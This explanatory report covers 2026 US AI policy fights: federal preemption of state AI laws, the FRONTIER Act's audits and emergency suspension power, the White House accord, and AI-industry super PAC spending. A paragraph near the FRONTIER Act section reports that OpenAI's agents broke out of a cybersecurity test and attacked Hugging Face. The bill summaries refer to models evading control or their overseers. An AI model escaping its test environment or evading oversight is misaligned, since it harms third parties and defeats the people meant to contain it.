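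Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026, within the deadline. The one-page memo establishing it, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), mostly quotes Trump's order and names no state law to challenge. Senate Democrats led by Ed Markey of Massachusetts had already introduced a bill to block the order, while Sacks defended the order as a way to resist "the most onerous and excessive state regulation" (CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*).

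The task force lasted nine months as a separate body. On 13 October 2026 Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body mainly exists to coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it also coordinates the department's civil suits on AI. It can therefore still sue states, but the lawyers whose only job had been to challenge state AI laws now work for an office with many other duties.

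### The list of onerous laws

The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and identify the "onerous" ones. These had to include laws that required models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that forced companies to make unconstitutional disclosures. He could also praise state laws that promoted innovation.

The list would not invalidate any state laws. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* advised companies to keep obeying state laws, including those of California and Texas, unless a court ordered otherwise, and warned that a lawsuit could take months or years. But other parts of the order depended on the list. The broadband condition applied to states with laws on it, and the Federal Communications Commission did not have to begin its work until the list was published.

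The Commerce Department missed the deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the department had neither finished nor announced the evaluation, and that its broadband rules and the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement were also late. Axios noted that the agencies had little time to write novel policies that would survive in court. The order also left a political problem unresolved. Putting SB 53 on the list would reopen the argument with Republicans who supported safety rules, while leaving it off would disappoint the companies and investors who wanted relief.

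### Broadband money

Cruz had tried in June 2025 to use BEAD broadband grants to make states observe the moratorium. Trump revived the idea but applied it only to "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for building its networks, which can cover training and other ways to increase internet use. The administration had greatly increased these funds by cutting states' proposed construction plans. The Commerce Department was to declare states with onerous AI laws ineligible for them "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

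The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the condition as withholding money from such states, without that qualification. The omission hid the main legal problem, which was that the condition needed a basis in the statute, and Congress had created the broadband programme in 2021 without mentioning state AI laws. A grant condition must also be clear and relate to the purpose of the money, and the Senate had just voted to remove a similar condition. The administration's best answer was that AI services depend on fast networks and that conflicting state rules would reduce the benefit of building them. That connection is weak, because a household can use a new cable whatever its state requires of AI developers.

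The order's instruction to other agencies about their discretionary grants was even weaker, since they only had to assess whether they could legally add such conditions.

The threatened broadband funds totalled about $20 billion in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). That month Arielle Roth, who runs the agency in charge of the programme, promised guidance "this summer". By early September the total was more than $21 billion and her agency had repeatedly postponed the guidance, according to Clark's *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved*. All states were waiting for this money, including those with no AI law that federal officials objected to, so the delay doesn't show that the administration was punishing particular states for regulating AI.

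The condition was also poorly targeted, because it would have threatened a larger share of funding in Republican-led Florida than in Democratic-led Illinois. Illinois won approval in August to spend $831 million of its $1.04 billion allocation on building networks, which left about a fifth of its money exposed. The approved share for construction was 20% in Florida and 21% in North Carolina. Unless the administration cancels the remainder, Florida has about four-fifths of its allocation at stake. Florida's Republican leaders had opposed preemption, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump Bid to Block State AI Rules Hits Big Deadline* (2026) listed the state with California and New York among those still advancing AI rules in March.

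In October 2026, the administration offered California $1.42 billion to build broadband networks on terms that would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). The terms did not cover AI laws, but they show that the threat to use broadband money against those laws was practical, which makes the lack of a similar condition on AI more striking.

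### The two commissions

Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. But the commission's power comes from a 1934 law on communications by wire and radio, and training a language model is neither. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to decide for themselves what a statute allows rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading, so the commission would have to persuade a court that the law covers AI developers' safety reports.

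Safety advocates might have gained from this proceeding if it led to a substantive federal standard, which could resemble the transparency rules that Anthropic had asked Congress to pass. A standard with few requirements would displace SB 53 and put little in its place. The order's call for minimal burdens favours the second outcome. The commission had no deadline to begin until the Commerce Department published its list.

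The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". It published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July, almost four months late. The FTC argued that consumers expect an AI system to pursue the aims they give it, so a company that secretly steers the system towards another aim may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. It concluded that a state law requiring deception must give way because federal law forbids it. Its example was Colorado's "recently revised" AI act.

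The FTC's argument is incomplete because the agency accepted that a company might avoid deceiving anyone by giving truthful information about its model's aims. That company could then obey both state and federal law, so the two would not directly conflict. A law against discrimination also does not necessarily require a system to produce falsehoods. If a hiring program ranks applicants by their likely performance, the employer can change how it uses the ranking or test whether the ranking predicts performance. The FTC would have a better case against a state that ordered a chatbot to misstate a fact, but Colorado's law did not expressly do so.

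The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which AI answers were accurate, and that the FTC could not use its general power over deceptive practices to override state laws that Congress had left in place. It also warned that vague rules would let officials pressure companies informally. The First Amendment objection is awkward for the administration, which had promised to stop AI censorship.

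The proposal was open for comment until 31 July, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) noted. Even a final policy statement would only set out how the FTC interprets the law, and a court would still have to agree before a state law stopped applying. But a company facing a state lawsuit could cite the statement in its defence. By late April, the Commerce Department had not given companies anything as useful for that purpose.

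None of this reasoning concerns catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require developers to make their models give particular answers. The FTC's theory grew out of the same complaint about "woke AI" as Trump's July 2025 order on federal purchasing.

### The recommendation to Congress

Trump needed a statute to preempt state laws, so the last part of the order directed Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to draft a recommendation for one. It would set a national framework and preempt conflicting state laws. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres and computing infrastructure, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

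These exemptions addressed objections that had helped defeat the moratorium, but they applied only to the recommendation. The litigation task force could still sue over a child-safety law, and the Commerce Department could still count such a law against a state that wanted broadband money. Frontier safety was not among the exemptions, although Trump allowed for "other topics". The White House released a four-page recommendation in March 2026.

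### The Colorado case

Colorado's law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care against discrimination in important decisions. Polis, the law's most powerful critic in the state, had reservations from the start and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. He had also supported the idea of a federal moratorium, so Trump did not need to persuade him. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026.

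On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block the law. It argued that Colorado was violating its freedom of speech by making it change its models' output. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department said Colorado was permitting some discrimination while punishing the rest, because the law exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

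This kind of claim was stronger than those the order had emphasised, because it did not depend on a burden on interstate commerce or on a federal AI regulation that did not exist. But it could not easily be used against SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because neither law treats people differently by race or sex.

Colorado revised the law before the original version took effect. By 1 July the FTC was calling it "recently revised", but was still citing it as an example of a law that might lead companies to deceive consumers.

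The lawsuit and the federal intervention probably gave Colorado's legislators another reason to act, but the law was unlikely to survive unchanged even without the executive order. Polis wanted changes, businesses had fought the law for two years, and it would have taken effect in June if the legislature had done nothing.

The case also shows that opposition to AI safety laws and opposition to AI discrimination laws, which the draft order had combined, can be separate. Musk had said in 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill, yet his company went to court against a discrimination law. The federal government's most visible action against a state AI law targeted the kind of law that civil rights groups wanted.

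### What other states did

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed his order. Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman then running for Congress, had sponsored it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than SB 53. It forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

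Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law mainly covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. They must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. The amendments lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

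New York's concessions are the most likely case of federal pressure weakening a state law, because the draft order leaked a month before Hochul signed the bill. But companies had lobbied against the bill since it passed, and California had already shown that a governor who wanted a safety law could choose disclosure rules over a ban on dangerous releases. Staying close to California's law also answered the complaint that state laws were becoming a patchwork. If Hochul had mainly feared the order, a veto would have been safer. She instead signed the type of law the administration had condemned in the draft, just after it had promised to sue over such laws.

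Legislators elsewhere kept working on safety rules. Illinois took up a frontier bill, SB 315. In California, two proposals from early 2025 dealt with the outside checks that SB 53 lacks. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify the safety of AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Both California bills predate the order, so they show that the state still had AI safety proposals to consider, not that it was defying Trump.

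States continued to enact AI laws in 2026. In *AI Regulation in 2026*, Niparko (2026) cited a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures of 1,539 AI bills introduced during the year and 280 enacted, and wrote that activity had grown since 2025. Those figures include every kind of AI law, so they cannot show whether legislators dropped or softened bills on catastrophic risk.

State officials were also willing to enforce older laws against AI companies. On 14 October 2026, attorneys general in eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Zweifel-Keegan explained in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the suits relied on state laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Such laws apply to every industry, and even supporters of the 2025 moratorium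 had said that states should keep enforcing them. The suits show that the order did not deter these attorneys general from acting against AI companies, though it had not been written mainly to stop such cases.

The clearest sign of deterrence came from Republican states. Axios reported in April that the White House was calling legislators there to change AI bills it disliked, and called this an improvised "whack-a-mole approach" in place of a federal policy. In Utah, White House officials opposed HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The bill, which was a safety measure in the sense that advocates use the term, did not pass the Republican-controlled legislature in the 2026 session.

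The order may have made those calls more threatening, because a state that ignored them could expect a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money. But the president could also pressure legislators in his own party in other ways, since they might want his endorsement or fear his criticism. He had much less influence over Democrats in California and New York, where the two most important frontier safety laws had passed. No court had struck down either law under the order.

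## Congress and the White House in 2026: preemption traded for safety rules

President Trump's executive order could put pressure on states, but only Congress could override their AI laws as a class. In 2025, Republican leaders twice sought preemption without offering federal rules to replace the state ones. In 2026, some Republicans proposed a trade in which states would lose much of their power over the most advanced models and the federal government would regulate those models itself. By July, three House Republicans were sponsoring a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous AI model.

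### The March framework

On 20 March 2026 the administration published the recommendations to Congress that Trump had ordered in December. Michael Kratsios and David Sacks prepared the four-page document, and Sacks's 130-day term as an adviser expired days later, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026).

Many of the proposals in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) addressed the concerns of groups that had helped defeat the moratorium. AI services that children were likely to use would have to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The framework proposed that Congress consider a federal law against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, and that it protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. People would be able to seek redress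 from federal agencies that tried to censor AI platforms. Officials wrote that training models on copyrighted works was lawful but that the courts should decide the question.

Only one recommendation dealt with the risks of frontier models. In it, the White House asked Congress to give national security agencies enough technical expertise to understand the models and plan for any dangers, in consultation with developers. The White House proposed no safety duty for the developers themselves, and it opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

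Its proposals on state law went much further. They would have barred states from regulating AI development, because officials considered it "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from penalising a developer for what someone else unlawfully did with its model. The first rule would probably have ended California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so safety advocates would have lost their main state laws and received almost nothing in return. The second would have prevented the kind of liability a16z complained about in 2024, when it said SB 1047 made developers liable for other people's misuse.

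Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act, two days before the framework. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft broadly shared the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, and that it would repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

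After failing twice in 2025 to get preemption through Congress, the administration and House Republican leaders hoped to attach it to a package of children's online safety bills with support in both parties, according to PYMNTS, which cited the Washington Post. Members who wanted those bills would have had to accept preemption too. But child-safety groups had fought the moratorium because they wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots. The March framework would have exempted "generally applicable" child protection laws, but a state law written specifically for chatbots might not have qualified.

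### The Obernolte and Trahan draft

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them. The sponsors argued in an op-ed that AI policy would last only if it was "written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

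The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposed to stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still apply general laws and regulate how people and companies used AI after its release. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, Tennessee's law on imitated voices and most child-safety laws would therefore probably have survived.

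Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office had listed some state laws that the draft would preempt, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks. The office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended nearly every kind of state AI law at a time when no frontier safety law was in force. This draft would have displaced the frontier safety laws that safety advocates had won since then and left most other state AI laws in place.

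In exchange, the sponsors offered a stricter federal version. The draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. It also defined catastrophic risk in nearly the same way: a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a model that helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

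Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan would have had to explain how they set risk thresholds, protected model weights, and managed the risk that a model used inside the company might get around its overseers. Any developer with more than $50 million in revenue would have had to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, about safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have had 24 hours to alert a law enforcement agency.

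The largest difference from SB 53 was outside auditing. Every six months, each of the larger developers would have had to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The auditor would also have had to judge whether the company's safety plan was good enough, which SB 53 leaves to the company.

The draft's test was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. That test could be lenient. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $100 million, which the benefits of a widely used model could easily exceed. An auditor might reasonably give extra weight to mass deaths, but the sponsors did not tell auditors to.

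A poor assessment would not by itself have led to a fine or stopped a release. The developer would have had to tell CAISI how it planned to respond to the findings, and CAISI could write rules on when companies had to correct problems. Fines would have applied to breaches such as refusing an auditor access or failing to follow the published plan. They could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold.

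The draft would also have established CAISI in statute for the first time. It authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the budget that the Associated Press reported in November, although Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. Other provisions had little to do with catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft would have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and barred AI companies from punishing staff who reported violations of federal AI law.

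States would have lost their powers as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have had a year to publish their safety plans and hire their first auditors. Since the freeze on state laws and the safety rules would both have expired after three years, states would have given up three years of authority in exchange for about two years of the main federal safeguards.

### Objections from both sides

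Safety groups raised the loudest early objections. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the draft turned the existing floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling and would stop states from responding to new harms. His group had started an advertising campaign in Trahan's state that week. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

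Steinhauser's test is fair, but the draft came closer to meeting it for frontier developers than he acknowledged, because its audits and daily fines went beyond anything in SB 53. He also said that states had done more to protect children and consumers, but the draft left most state laws in those areas in place. Carson made the better objection that AI was changing quickly, and that under the draft a state that discovered a new danger in how companies trained their models would have had to wait three years or persuade Congress to act.

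Some industry groups also opposed the draft, as did civil society and labour organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that Trahan was at odds with House Democratic leaders, who were preparing their own AI agenda for the midterm elections, and that the White House's position was unclear. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that many observers therefore doubted the draft would get out of committee.

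The draft had supporters outside Congress. Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, written for the Lexington Institute think tank, called the draft arguably the most important action Congress had ever taken on AI. Steidler thought the need for it was clear from Mythos, a model Anthropic had described to the administration in April and judged too dangerous for public release.

### The FRONTIER Act

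On 23 July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which turned the frontier safety part of their June draft into a separate bill. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety plan | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
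| Outside checks | Licensed auditor every six months | Independent compliance audit every year, plus a licensed assessor for the very largest developers |
| Federal overseer | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | None | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary |
| State rules blocked | Any that specifically regulate AI development | New duties on developers to disclose, audit or report incidents related to catastrophic risk |
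| Expiry of preemption | After three years | No date in the preemption section |

The bill required a licensed assessor only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Scott Franklin of Florida, a Republican sponsor, said the bill applied to a "handful of companies" and not to startups, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The new thresholds largely addressed the "Little Tech" complaint. A company with almost no sales would not have needed a safety plan, even if it had spent billions of investors' money on a rival to the best models. This exemption would please venture capitalists, but the company's model could be as dangerous as one from an established firm.

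The most striking addition was an emergency power. The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026) proposed letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed if the Secretary made a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 had warned, with little basis, that founders might be jailed under that bill. The *FRONTIER Act*, which did include prison terms, had three Republican sponsors.

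A clause would also have given companies some protection by barring federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This might have made it harder to repeat the temporary export control the administration placed on an Anthropic model in June, depending on the reasons officials gave.

The bill blocked fewer state laws than the June draft, but perhaps for longer. States could regulate the use of AI and pass laws specifically to protect children from it. They could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure, auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California might have been able to argue that the word "new" let it keep duties it had already imposed, though the sponsors said they wanted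 a single national standard.

Some supporters of federal oversight thought the bill too weak in practice. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, pointed out that the new Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power, dangerous systems could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back in.

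Incidents with AI agents that summer made the sponsors' case easier to explain. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, apparently referring to this breakout, said at the bill's introduction that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But she and the other sponsors had published most of the bill's main ideas seven weeks earlier, so the breakout cannot have been their original reason for writing it.

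### From vetting to a voluntary accord

The White House was less consistent than the House sponsors. In May, after Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos, the White House considered vetting the most powerful models before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June instead set up voluntary reviews by federal agencies. Broadband Breakfast described the order as a scaled-back measure that retreated from stricter oversight of the industry.

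In September, the leading companies publicly supported stronger AI safety rules than the president did. Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Within days, according to Axios, Trump rejected guardrails on AI and wrote that the only one it needed was a strong and smart president.

On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it called for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, all ideas familiar to safety advocates. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it was voluntary and no court could enforce it. Most of the six companies had also made voluntary promises to President Biden in 2023, and the accord's main advance on those promises was the use of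 outside auditors.

Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The choice of an intelligence official fit the AI Action Plan, which had treated dangerous models as a national security issue.

### Substance or vocabulary

Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin had accepted much of the safety advocates' programme by the summer of 2026. Their bill required published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports, and it included a power to stop a dangerous model. It went further than SB 53 and in some ways further than SB 1047, which had no comparable emergency power. However, the sponsors were only three Republicans, and the bill's referral to two committees did not require a vote by either. The sponsors also wanted preemption in return, so their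 support for the bill does not show that they would have supported the safety rules alone.

The White House had adopted more of the advocates' vocabulary than their policies. Trump talked about superintelligence and outside auditors, but he still opposed binding rules. His administration's March framework would have cancelled state safety laws without replacing them with federal duties for developers.

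OpenAI is harder to classify. It also called for federal rules in 2023 and 2024, when Congress was unlikely to pass any. Supporting a specific bill with audits and large fines would be better evidence of its intentions, especially if the bill left stricter state laws in force.

The bargain is evidence about whether the advocates' influence backfired. A bill that wrote their ideas into federal law attracted some Republicans, which would be surprising if Republicans and companies had mainly objected to the ideas. The House sponsors seem to have cared more about who made the rules. The state laws also gave safety advocates bargaining power. Before SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Republicans could propose preemption without offering anything on catastrophic risk. After those laws passed, a bill to displace them needed a federal substitute to win Democratic support.

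### The position in early December

The bargain was failing by the end of November, after Democrats had won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems helped build new models with little human involvement.

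The change would meet Carson's objection, because the federal law would become a floor that states could exceed. It would also remove most of what companies stood to gain, because California could still demand more than Congress did and developers would again have to follow the strictest state's rules. A Republican who had joined the bill to get one national standard would have little reason to keep supporting it. Trahan would still need some Republican support, since Democrats would be short of the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster and Trump could veto the bill. H.R. 9925 would lapse when the old Congress ended in early January, so she would have to introduce her version again.

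Democrats had not decided who would handle AI in the new Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a special House panel, but some future committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Chris Van Hollen, who favoured a joint House and Senate committee on AI, lost the Senate Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Lau and colleagues wrote that Schumer had not stated his position.

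In November, House members from both parties formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. More than two dozen members had joined by the start of December. They planned to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctioned or was compromised. They would use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what had happened and advise Congress. As an informal group, the caucus cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. Its founders put "AI safety" in its name less than two years after Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

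## The super PAC contest in the 2026 elections

While Congress debated preempting state AI laws in exchange for safety rules, two networks of super PACs were spending money from the AI industry on opposite sides. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which technology investors launched in August 2025, wanted one light national standard to replace state laws. Public First started a few months later and wanted stricter rules.

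### How investors built Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched about six weeks after the Senate struck out the moratorium. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and again in February 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million in September 2025. By late November 2026 the network's committees had reported raising $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of political money. These four donors therefore supplied more than nine-tenths of the total.

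The network said it had raised more than $125 million in 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put its reported receipts for that year at $50.8 million. Most of the difference was probably money that had been pledged but not yet received. In late 2025 Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* credited Andreessen and Horowitz with $50 million and Brockman with another $50 million, in each case twice what the network had received.

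The founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network of super PACs. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The groups backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a progressive who lost her Senate primary in California, and $40 million helping Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said members of both parties were afraid that the AI industry would repeat this.

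Like Fairshake, Leading the Future set up a separate committee for each party. Think Big spends on Democratic races and American Mission on Republican ones. Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit, runs issue ads against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors. In October 2026 the network added Building the Future, a committee to support candidates who favour data centres.

Like Fairshake before it, the network also ran ads on subjects other than its own. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the ad did not explicitly mention AI and referred only to his support for technology investment to "defeat China". NBC News reported that in Illinois, Think Big praised two former Democratic members of Congress for votes such as those they cast for the Affordable Care Act.

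The network annoyed the White House by helping both parties. One of its two strategists, Josh Vlasto, had worked for Chuck Schumer, and a person familiar with Trump's thinking called the arrangement "a slap in the face", Popular Information reported. The investors evidently cared more about having a friendly Congress than about which party controlled it.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

Brad Carson, the Democrat who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Carson told the Los Angeles Times that Leading the Future was "the forcing function" because its attempt to repeat the crypto campaign meant his side had to respond. Safety advocates' electoral spending in 2026 was therefore partly a reaction to the industry's, although effective altruist donors had already tried to elect Carrick Flynn in 2022.

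Public First has the same structure as its rival. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a third committee, also called Public First, can support either. A parent nonprofit, Public First Action, does not have to disclose its donors.

Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and that the group could not use them to influence any candidate's election. The gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because money that pays for a nonprofit's staff and issue advertising frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's employees also gave directly to the super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.15 million from them, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

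Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News (2026) later wrote that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, but it seems to have counted a second gift that came after the total was announced. If the June figure is right, other donors had supplied $60 million. Most of them are not publicly known, which leaves the group open to criticism because it campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

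In its July announcement, Anthropic also called for much stronger regulation than it had in 2025. It said transparency rules were no longer enough and that governments should be able to slow or block the release of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. A power to block releases is closer to the licensing Altman proposed in 2023 than to SB 53, so it is easier to criticize as regulatory capture.

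Some critics on the left saw little difference between the two networks. The Nation (2026) complained that both opposed candidates who promised to confront the AI lobby. Its main example was North Carolina, where Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more than $1.6 million in the last week of a primary to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat Nida Allam, a progressive county commissioner. Public First had a good tactical reason to support Foushee, who sat on the House Democrats' AI commission, but its choice suggests that it wanted influence over AI legislation more than it wanted to elect the candidate most hostile to AI companies.

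### The attempt to organise conservatives

By late October, Public First had reported spending $15.6 million in support of Democratic candidates and $6.5 million in support of Republicans. Of the Democratic total, $13.2 million supported Alex Bores in New York. Outside his race, the group spent nearly three times as much supporting Republicans as Democrats.

Other advocates tried to recruit conservative activists. Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety and began as an alliance of left and right. The speakers and organisers at its March 2026 meeting in a New York church hall included Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known in the climate group Sunrise Movement. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally near the White House on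 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the left and right worked too differently for the original plan to succeed (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026).

In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. This demand went further than anything in SB 53. Trump's order of 2 June made such reviews voluntary.

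Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, accused the safety movement of repackaging its programme for a new audience. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, claimed that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years. That sum includes money for left-of-centre causes and general grantmaking, so it does not measure spending on AI. Kremer replied that Dustin Moskovitz had not given to the Center for several years, that Humans First had separated from it before she joined, and that she had taken none of his money.

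Schachtel had a fair point about the organisation's origins, but that doesn't show its supporters' views were manufactured. Bannon had campaigned against the moratorium a year earlier, before Humans First existed. Kremer said she had joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or kill themselves.

### The New York primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that whoever won the June primary would in effect win the seat. If Bores lost, other state legislators would see that sponsoring a similar law might hurt their own careers.

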